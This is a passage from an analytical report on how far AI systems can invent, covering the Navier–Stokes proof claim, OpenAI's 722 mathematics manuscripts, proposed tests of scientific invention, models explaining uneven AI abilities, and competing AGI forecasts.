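The novelty of the ideas is harder to establish. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change that everyone had missed can solve a famous problem. Bloom has written informal accounts of the five proofs, but experts have not yet fully absorbed them. The paper also acknowledges the other limit of the test, which measures "the ability to solve problems, not to find them". It quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right statement much harder than proving it.

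### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's most famous result concerns the equations for how fluids flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with a density of 1, they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0.

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* measures how sticky the fluid is, and **f** is an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

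On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that blow-up is possible in the Navier-Stokes equations. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours turning the proof into Lean code. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at $6–10 million.

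The proof is very probably correct. The Lean code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians now agree on it. The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution two days after the announcement, but its approval takes much longer.

There is more doubt about whether OpenAI solved the problem that experts cared about. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof depends on an outside force **f**, which the model designed to make the flow blow up. The Clay Institute's official problem statement allows this, but most experts want to know what happens when **f** is zero. Three mathematicians have since proved that the model's method cannot be extended to that case, which remains open.

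People had also already developed most of the method. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years learning how to design a force that causes blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then used their method, with help from AI, on a fluid without friction (*ν* = 0). They published on 7 September, a day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. The company denies using their prompts or proofs.

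Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the problem had already been stated, and the company chose it after hearing rumours that somebody was about to solve it. Completing the proof was still hard, since specialists had not managed it. But the human research programme and the wording of the prize led to the choice of an artificial force over the question experts found more interesting, so the result is little evidence about the model's judgement of what matters.

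The proof has so far done little for human understanding. It is 166 pages long, and several mathematicians told NPR that it was close to unreadable. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any insight from it. Poor writing doesn't make the proof less original, but any new ideas in it will lead to much less further work if nobody can find them.

### What became of the 722 manuscripts

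On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists famous problems among them, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

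OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

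Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. People still had to check the rest by reading them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

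Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the open problem and decide whether it matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. This is one person's judgement of one field, but it suggests that the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much important mathematics they contain.

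OpenAI says it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate (the result is about 9%), because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, so that mathematicians could learn much more about what it can do.

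Part of the release might belong higher on the ladder, because several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. They think these questions were too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this and has not published its prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the model can already pose problems that it can solve. It usually takes years to find out whether such problems are fruitful, because that depends on whether other mathematicians build on them.

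OpenAI's earlier paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, says that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean code, while the AI generated the mathematical arguments. That settles who found the proofs, and a similar statement about who found the questions would resolve much of the present uncertainty.

### Discoveries without a proof checker

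Most sciences have nothing like Lean, so it is harder to tell what an AI system contributed. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a laboratory might reply that it had studied the enzyme for years and had shared its findings with the model.

Both could be right if the model added something to work already under way. But people would then have chosen the subject and laid the groundwork, so the discovery would be at most a partial case of solving a stated problem. A dated record would show how much the model contributed if it listed what the laboratory gave the model, what the model proposed, and which experiments confirmed the proposal. Without such a record, the announcement would be weak evidence of invention.

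Testers can avoid some of this confusion by using research questions that people have answered but not yet published. The First Proof project did this in mathematics, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Its contributors drew the problems from their own research, and the problems' short proofs had never appeared in print or online. In the second round, four AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary prose, and thirty experts judged the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that received a passing grade.

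The experts also assessed novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, none of which Lean can check. Their verdicts were partly subjective, and the organisers would have to repeat the whole assessment for every new system. Other sciences could use a similar design, with the original researchers among the judges, although those researchers might favour their own approach. It would still test only problem-solving, because people would have chosen every question.

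### Relativity from the books of 1911

Hassabis has proposed a test for the highest level of invention. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911, then see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal (2026) calls this the Einstein Test. No system appears to have passed it.

The date gives the system a considerable head start. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates about 0.012 degrees (43 arcseconds) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein needed four more years to find the equations that connect matter to curved space and time.

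Examiners could check a proposed theory by calculation. In general relativity, the extra rotation of a planet's orbit in each revolution is

Δ*φ* = 6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *GM*/*c*² is about 1.477 km for the Sun, *a* is the planet's average distance from it, and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, *a* is 57.9 million km and *e* is 0.206. This gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about 0.104 arcseconds, per revolution. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds.

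Getting this number right would not be enough, because a system could find the formula in the old text. Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published it in 1898 from an argument that physicists later rejected. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check. In 1911 Einstein published a figure of 0.83 arcseconds for light that just grazes the Sun, while general relativity gives about 1.75. Nobody measured the bending successfully until 1919, so a system could not have fitted its theory to the answer.

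Keeping later knowledge out of the training data would be difficult. Old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Developers usually train a model on example answers written by people today, who know that space is curved. They could test for leaks by asking about the First World War or searching the text for later terms, but neither check would rule out a stray paragraph about Einstein's theory.

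If a system trained only on text from before 1911 failed to invent general relativity, the cause might be a lack of inventive ability or simply too little text. Far less writing survives from that period than today's models train on, and a model trained on too little may not even be able to follow the physics of its time. To help separate these explanations, developers could train a second model on the same amount of text with some explanations of general relativity added. If the second model could not understand the theory, the first model's failure would be almost no evidence about its inventive ability. The failure would be more informative if the second model understood the theory well, though nearly every physicist of 1911 would also have failed.

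A success would be impressive, but its significance would depend on how the test was run. Suppose the system makes 10,000 attempts and one of them contains the right equations. An examiner who already knows the answer can pick it out, but Einstein had to recognise it himself. The system should therefore have to commit to one theory before anyone looks. If the examiners ask for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, the system also only has to solve a problem they have stated, whereas Einstein decided for himself that Newton's theory needed replacing.

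The test also covers only one theory, chosen by people who know it was within reach in 1911. A broader version would use many dates and fields, including times when ideas that seemed promising led nowhere. A system that did well on it would show the judgement that lets scientists pick good problems without hindsight.

### Counting ideas

Controlled studies of creativity usually test whether ideas are both new and good. With only one of these criteria, a random string of words or a copied masterpiece could count as creative.

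Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, tried to measure both conditions. Their SciAidanBench test has 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force of nature. The model gives one idea after another, and the count ends when an idea makes too little sense or is too similar to an earlier one. The model's score is the average number of acceptable ideas per question.

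One of the checks on novelty turns each idea into a long list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates

novelty = 1 − (similarity to the closest earlier idea).

If a new idea has similarities of 0.40, 0.62 and 0.88 to the three before it, its novelty is 0.12. This is below the minimum of 0.15, so the count ends there. A language model also judges similarity. It scores how well each idea answers the question from 0 to 100, and an idea must score at least 15 for the count to continue.

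Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question, and 31–35 when it could reason at length first. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged about 10 and o3 about 25. The stronger models were also very uneven, giving dozens of ideas on some questions and few on others. These models were already old in late 2026, so the scores matter less than what the method can measure.

Because one bad idea ends the count, a high score partly reflects consistency. If a model has the same chance *q* of failing at each step, it will produce (1 − *q*)/*q* acceptable ideas on average. An average of 18 corresponds to a failure rate of about 5.3%, and an average of 35 to about 2.8%. The model may have nearly doubled its score by making fewer mistakes rather than by having more original ideas.

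The more serious problem is that SciAidanBench compares each idea only with the model's own earlier answers. A model that listed 30 standard textbook methods could score very well without suggesting anything new to science. The bar for quality is also low, since an idea has to make some sense but doesn't have to work. The test is a reasonable measure of how long a model can keep producing different suggestions. That ability may help a scientist who is stuck, but it is far from the ability to make a breakthrough conjecture.

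The study compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether they are more creative than scientists. To test that, scientists would have to answer the same questions, and experts would have to judge the ideas without knowing their source. Someone should then test the best ideas, because an original idea can still fail in the laboratory.

### Recombination

People invent largely by recombining existing ideas, so the common objection that language models only recombine what they have read would rule out nearly all human invention too. Einstein built general relativity out of existing geometry, special relativity and his own earlier thoughts about falling. Picasso drew on Cézanne and on African sculpture. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar point about mathematics, where the arrangement of the ideas may be the only new part of a solution.

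The better version of the objection is about selection. The ideas in a library can be combined in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of them useless. An inventor has to choose which combinations to try and then recognise a good one. In mathematics, a proof checker can do much of the recognising once somebody has stated the problem, which may be why AI systems have advanced so quickly there. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that discovering new knowledge may require combining language models with evolutionary methods, as his laboratory's AlphaEvolve does. Such a method generates many variants, keeps those that score best and varies them again. However, it needs a way to score the variants, and none exists for a question that nobody has asked yet.

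Selecting good work is even harder in art, because a new genre can change the standard for judging it. Many viewers in 1907 would have rated Picasso's early steps towards cubism poorly, and a judge trained only on earlier paintings might well have done the same. So an AI system that founded a new art form could fail a creativity test at first, while one that produced excellent imitations of existing styles would pass.

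The recombination argument removes a reason to think these systems could never invent, but it doesn't show that they can already choose well among the combinations. Apart from the unexplained questions in OpenAI's October release, the successes described here began with a problem that people had chosen.

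## Why abilities are uneven: models and small experiments

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why AI systems can settle an Erdős conjecture yet tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Most of these explanations rely on mathematical models or very small networks, because nobody can list everything a large model has learned.

### Where the word came from

"Jagged" in this sense comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first released in September 2023. A peer-reviewed journal published the study in March 2026 (D^3 Institute at Harvard, 2026). Only some of the consultants could use GPT-4. The researchers chose one set of tasks that suited GPT-4 and another that it would get wrong without careful guidance.

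In the first set, consultants developed an idea for a new shoe and planned its launch. Graders scored the work of those with GPT-4 about 32% higher. In the second, consultants had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in interviews with staff. Without AI, 84% of consultants got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short guide to using it. Graders still found the AI-assisted recommendations, even the wrong ones, more coherent.

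The researchers called this boundary a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seemed about equally difficult fell on different sides of it. They picked tasks from both sides, so the experiment doesn't show how common such failures are, but it is good evidence that skilled people can miss them.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote about "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024, citing a model that could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, pointed Karpathy to it, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it before (O'Toole, 2026, in *Phrase*).

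*Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever's view that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. His view describes the unevenness but does not explain why it occurs.

### Known points and the gaps between them

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number that varies unpredictably along the line, so answers tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. An AI system has the correct answers at randomly placed points, averaging *λ* per unit of length. Elsewhere, it draws a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side, which gives the best guess it can make.

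If a task is a distance *u* from the nearest known point on one side and *v* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

*error* = *uv* / (*u* + *v*).

This is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. The average over a gap of length *L* is *L*/6. Long gaps therefore have larger errors, and they also contain more of the tasks. The average gap is 1/*λ* long, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/*λ*. The central result is that, over all tasks,

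*average error* = 1 / (3*λ*).

Doubling the density of known points halves the average error. But users still meet twice the error that the average gap would suggest.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the 8-metre spans. The table applies his error formula to this bridge and to one with twice as many supports.

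| | Spans of 2 and 8 metres | Spans of 1 and 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Average span | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average span under a walker | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Average error for a walker | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Largest error | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the walk on long spans | 80% | 80% |

A benchmark with one question per span would give an average error of 0.83 for the first bridge, lower than the 1.13 that users experience. Even a correct average would not show how the error differs between the ends of a span and the middle of a long one.

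Users cannot tell where the errors lie because they see an overall score but not the known points. Suppose a user can accept an average error of up to 1. In the first bridge example, a user who can't see the known points should not use the system at all, while a user who could see them could rely on it for 43% of tasks, those on the short spans and near the ends of the long ones. A reliable warning when the system is unsure would therefore be valuable even if its answers didn't improve. Users can learn from experience where a system is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

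Gans assumes that users can't see the gaps. The consultant study supports this assumption, since even wrong recommendations looked better with GPT-4's help. His model takes the gaps as given, so it explains their consequences better than their cause.

### A network that learned half a lesson

Tsiokos (2026) looked for a cause of uneven ability in a task simple enough to know completely (*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*). A board has five slots, and each of four records puts a weight into one of them. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1 and classes it as low (up to 12), middle (13–23) or high (24 or more).

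A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a middle board leaves it unchanged. When the mode is off, the next board is low with probability ½, middle with ¼ and high with ¼. When it is on, the probabilities for low and high swap. The correct prediction can differ between two sequences that both end on a middle board, because the mode then depends on earlier boards.

Tsiokos trained small networks to predict the category of the next board. He gave them the records but not the totals, and never rewarded them for adding correctly. On ordinary sequences, their average error was at most 0.0003 bits (zero is perfect), compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that used the current board but not the earlier ones. But on specially constructed sequences, their worst predictions were as far off as if they had confused the two modes.

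He then used probes, simple classifiers for reading a chosen quantity from a network's internal numbers. After training, a probe could read slot 1's total on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before. For the other four slots, which were never needed for the prediction, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still read those totals about 38% of the time, so the information had become harder to read but had not disappeared. In another version of the task, any slot could matter, and the simple probe read all five totals on 88–95% of boards.

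A related set of networks put boards in the wrong category 473 times over three runs, with 24,435 possible boards per run. Of these errors, 433 involved totals right beside a cutoff, although boards that close to a cutoff make up less than 4% of all possible boards.

Tsiokos examined 162 selected sequences and found that the network made inaccurate predictions in 42. In 20 of these, the network had also misread the current board. In three, the problem was linked to carrying information forward, and the other 19 remained unexplained. The partly learned lower layer therefore accounts for at most about half of these failures, unless it also caused some of the unexplained ones.

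Other experiments changed one thing at a time. Some networks also learned to output the totals, but the part that made predictions did not receive them. Feeding the totals to that part cut the misreadings in three runs from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. When Tsiokos supplied exact totals, the networks misread at most two boards, but only one of those three runs passed all his tests of prediction.

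Knowledge of the totals was also easily lost. After a single training update aimed only at prediction, a network that had added perfectly got as few as five of 1,555 test sums right. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, although Tsiokos did not establish the exact mechanism.

The connection experiment is the best evidence here against a pure coverage account like Gans's. The networks had the same training data, so gaps in it cannot explain why the connected ones did better. A system can have useful information and still not use it in its answer.

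### Thinking that leaves little record

Mineault and colleagues attribute this unevenness to the training data. Text and pictures mostly show the products of human thought rather than the thinking itself. A published proof seldom includes the abandoned attempts, and a finished program doesn't show when the programmer noticed that something was wrong. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for abilities that leave little trace in the data, including monitoring one's own work, changing a failing strategy, lifelong learning, and inferring a new explanation from an observation.

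The chess app's invalid positions are one piece of evidence. Claude Code did not switch to a better strategy even after repeated feedback, although the app already used software libraries that could have checked the positions. The example fits the argument well, but it is only one task.

METR's time horizons provide a second piece of evidence. If a system had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5). The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview and about 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means success falls more slowly on long tasks.

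Suppose people, recent models and a system with a constant risk of failure each have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes. On the curves that Mineault and colleagues use, the chance of completing a 16-hour task would be about 20% for people, 3% for the recent models and 0.06% for the constant-risk system. The models' ratio hardly changed while their 50% horizon grew from four minutes to 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues infer that models make fewer mistakes per step but have not become better at recovering from them.

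The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, its success rate may fall slowly with task length even if it never repairs a mistake. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were partly like this. Differences in skill between people would lower the human ratio in the same way.

Mineault and colleagues also surveyed the 37 benchmarks that companies reported when they released GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Few tested the missing abilities, though ARC-AGI-2 and a test of customer support were clear exceptions. Another survey found that most of 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets covered vision and language, which AI systems already handle well. This overlap cannot show that a lack of brain data causes the weaknesses, since models learned vision and language without such data. Perhaps AI and neuroscience both began with what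 was easiest to measure.

Mineault and colleagues propose training models on recordings of people thinking aloud, eye movements and brain activity, with about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. No one knows yet whether this would work. Developers may not need such recordings, because a model can learn from its own attempts at a problem when a program can check the result. Mineault and colleagues accept that ordinary AI research may remove the unevenness first. They wrote that models struggle in unfamiliar situations with unknown rules, but within weeks Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 weakened that example.

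### What more scale should do

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as dividing a limited amount of adjustment to the model's parameters among its abilities. Most of it goes to abilities that quickly improve the developers' chosen score. Suppose that score gives long-term consistency a weight of only 0.01, and nothing else in training encourages it. Training then favors consistency only a hundredth as strongly as it would at a weight of 1. More training of the same kind improves consistency slowly while other abilities improve faster.

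Abilities compete only partly, because related ones can help each other. Shu and Wei ran no experiments, but Tsiokos's networks behaved roughly as Shu and Wei's theory suggests. Only the slot totals that the task rewarded became readable.

Karpathy offers a less formal version, according to unsigned notes that share Mitchell's title, *Jagged Intelligence*. In this account, models become strongest where a program can check their answers, as in mathematics and coding, and where companies happen to add data. For example, GPT-4's improvement at chess reportedly owed much to someone at OpenAI adding a large collection of games. The notes are second-hand, so they are weak evidence for the chess story.

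| Explanation | If developers only scale up | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Gans | Errors shrink, but relative unevenness stays | Filling the largest gaps; showing users where errors are likely |
| Shu and Wei | Performance improves, but neglected abilities lag | Rewarding those abilities directly |
| Mineault and colleagues | Tasks get longer, but weak recovery from mistakes may persist | Training on the process of thinking |
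| Karpathy | Strengths follow the data and the checkable rewards | Adding data or rewards for the weak areas |

Gans predicts that scaling will leave relative unevenness unchanged, even though the gaps themselves get smaller. In his model, scaling adds known points at random, which shrinks the gaps without otherwise changing their pattern. With an average gap of 1, about 9% of tasks fall in gaps longer than 4. Doubling the density of known points cuts that to 0.3%. So a system could remain jagged and still meet the strict standard, if even its weakest abilities eventually reached the best human level.

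His model also suggests that targeted work becomes more valuable as systems grow. Spacing the known points evenly, without adding any, would halve the average error. Once a system has many points, filling the remaining large gaps is a better use of effort than adding more points at random.

Recent history doesn't clearly favour one explanation. Leading models now cope with most reworded school mathematics and have improved rapidly on unfamiliar games, so at least some gaps close. But companies changed model size, training data, rewards and harnesses over the same period, and published scores can't show how much each change contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train several models of different sizes on the same mixture of data and rewards, then train another set with extra practice in one weak ability. If the weakness shrank only in the second set, increasing model size alone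 would not fix it.

### From toy tasks to large systems

Tsiokos's networks have about 40,000 weights, whereas large language models have billions. The study is a single-author preprint that used three runs per condition and one family of tasks. We therefore can't use its figure of 20 failures out of 42 to estimate how often a large model fails for the same reason.

The problem could be milder in large models because they train on an enormous range of tasks, and a quantity that is useless for one task may be necessary for another. The toy networks retained all five totals in readable form when any slot could matter. But a large model has to combine far more pieces of knowledge, so there are more chances for one of them not to reach the answer.

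The warnings about measurement carry over better. One small network is enough to prove that a low average error can hide serious failures, and that a fact can be readable inside a network without influencing its output. Large models' failures on SaliTrap look similar, since the models often had the relevant knowledge but produced plans that didn't account for it. To find out whether the cause is the same, researchers would have to look inside those models and change how that knowledge reaches the answer.

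## How the gaps are used in forecasts of AGI

Anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive has to guess how fast the remaining gaps will close. In October 2026 Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. Critics consider much the same missing abilities and conclude that AGI is far off.

### Hassabis's dates

When Hassabis and Shane Legg started DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated from growth in computing power and progress in algorithms and expected AGI in about 20 years. Hassabis recalled this in the April 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* and said they were "pretty much on track". He was vaguer in 2023, when Fortune quoted him as expecting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". He has given many dates since then.

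| When he spoke | What he said | What that implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2025 | Just after 2030 | About 2031 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, perhaps 2029 | 2029–2031 |
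| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

The earliest figure in the table comes from *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), and the March figure comes from *AI that can match humans at any task will be here* (Browne, 2025). In May 2025, Hassabis appeared on stage with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who predicted AGI just before 2030 (Axios, *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, 2025). A year later, *DeepMind CEO* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hassabis still broadly expected AGI in 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. He told a Stanford audience that he expected it in 2030, "plus or minus a year", in a conversation published by McDowell (2026).

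Reports of his earlier figures differ. *The Wall Street Journal* put his previous estimate at three to five years, while *The Free Press Journal* says other outlets cite longer ones from Davos and New Delhi and calls the trajectory disputed. Most of the conflict arises because he gave the figures at different times. In May 2026, "2030 plus or minus a year" meant roughly three to five years, and the Chinese outlet *The Paper* reports the Stanford forecast in those words. The longer figures come from January and February.

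Hassabis's forecasts are still inconsistent in one way. In the same week at Davos that he told Kantrowitz AGI was five to ten years away, he spoke on a panel transcribed by the World Economic Forum. When the moderator reminded him that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". But a 50% chance by the end of 2030 puts half the probability before the five-to-ten-year range begins. He probably meant the range loosely, so a shift of a year or two between interviews may mean very little.

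The shift during 2026 is larger than that. The middle of his range moved more than four years closer, from mid-2033 in January to spring 2029 in October. Tom's Guide quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer". That describes 2026 well, but not the longer record, because the middle of his January 2025 range was early 2029, almost exactly where it is now.

### What changed besides the date

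Hassabis was already using the same definition in January 2025, and he repeated it at Davos and in April 2026. When an interviewer asked him in May 2025 why he and Brin disagreed, he said he had "quite a high bar", according to Benzinga's *Why Google's Demis Hassabis Disagrees With Co-Founder Sergey Brin*.

His list of missing abilities changed only a little. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into steps), long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. At Davos he also named continual learning, world models and physical skill. In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, better memory, planning over years and consistency. He also named reasoning in another interview that month, according to Tom's Guide. He does not appear to have publicly removed any item because a system had mastered it.

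His estimate of how much new science the list requires did change. At Davos he told Kantrowitz that AGI might need one or two big breakthroughs beyond scaling up existing ideas, and that if pushed he would side with those who think it does. In April he put the chance that such a breakthrough was still missing at about 50/50. By May, according to Axios, he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

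His main reason was that AI agents had started to work. He told Semafor that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. At Stanford he added that several things had arrived sooner than he expected. These are good reasons to expect faster progress in general, partly because better coding tools speed up AI research. They have less to do with whether a system can pose a great question or keep what it learns on the job.

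The Paper says the October forecast is also based on the progress of Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, but does not quote him saying so. If the forecast does rely on that progress, the reason is weak, because a system can get much better at predicting how a drug binds to a protein without becoming more general.

Hassabis also wants people to hurry. Shortly after telling Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", he told Axios that he had picked some of his terms to be "a little bit provocative" so that governments and economists would prepare. He was talking about his wording, not his dates, but someone who wants to create urgency has a motive to stress the early end of a range.

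### Other people's dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote the most direct reply. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared Hassabis's Stanford forecast with the longer one he gave at Davos in January, and sided with the Davos forecast. Marcus shares Hassabis's definition of AGI but rejects the Stanford date, writing that "We won't see AGI this decade" for exactly the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos.

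Marcus is right that the two forecasts barely overlap. But the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos were about the systems of January 2026, which he called "nowhere near" true invention. Concluding "not this decade" from them also requires a claim about how slowly the gap will close, and the post doesn't include one. The disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds. A forecast of early 2031 would agree with Marcus that AGI won't arrive this decade, and Hassabis held that view in May 2025.

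Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecasts an earlier date than Hassabis but describes the AI differently. In January 2025 he forecast systems "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two or three years, Browne reports. He had also predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model could do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, and on the Davos panel he said this would not turn out to be "that far off". The words "almost all" and "many" allow for gaps in ability, while Hassabis's "all" does not.

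Amodei's forecast depends on a loop in which models write code and do AI research, which produces better models. He said then that models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. His record on such claims is mixed. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* recalls his prediction in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by that September, which wasn't true even at Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), however, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of its merged code in May. He was wrong about the date, but less wrong than a critic who dismissed the whole idea would have been. An engineer's job also includes more than writing code, so these figures don't show that models can do most of it.

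Andrej Karpathy puts AGI about ten years away in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. This economic definition is stricter than OpenAI's because it covers every such task. The missing abilities he names include continual learning, which Hassabis also lists.

Yann LeCun objects to the method more than to any forecast date. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He avoids the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure large models would be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question was whether they would be all of it. If LeCun is right, rapid progress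 in language models is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because developers would still have to build something else.

### From missing abilities to a distant date

The case for a distant AGI, which the forum post makes most fully, comes down to this:

1. AGI requires every cognitive ability humans have.
2. Current systems lack several of them.
3. Each missing ability needs a research breakthrough.
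4. Breakthroughs of this kind usually take decades.

Therefore AGI is probably decades away.

The first premise is the strict standard, and the evidence for the second is good. The third is wrong because a system can lack an ability without needing a new idea to gain it. Astra could explore an unknown game within six months of ARC-AGI-3's release, although a critic could easily have said at the time of release that this required a new kind of system. OpenAI has published too little about Astra's training to show what made this possible, but Astra did not need weights that change during play.

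The forum post supports the fourth premise by noting that researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades, with papers on hierarchical planning dating from the early 1990s. But a problem's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will take to solve. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that biologists had determined about 150,000 protein structures in 50 years, and that most people thought it would take another ten or 20 years to have enough data and the right algorithms, but AlphaFold succeeded anyway. He also described DeepMind's first attempt at the video game Pong, in which the system went months without winning a point and then quite suddenly began to win whole games. A score of zero may therefore be weak evidence of how far away success is.

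These stories come from a man recalling his successes, and both tasks had a clear measure of success, which learning over a career and choosing a good research question lack. Catastrophic forgetting, for instance, remains unsolved after more than three decades. So the argument fails as a general rule about gaps, but it could still be right about one or two of them, and one is enough under the strict standard.

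### From closed gaps to a near date

Optimists argue from the same history in the other direction:

1. Systems have repeatedly overcome weaknesses soon after critics pointed them out.
2. The remaining weaknesses are of the same kind.

Therefore they will probably be gone within a few years too.

The first premise has plenty of support. AI systems went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving them in little more than a year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Cotra of METR, who is not sceptical about AI, said in the title of her essay that she had underestimated it again. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

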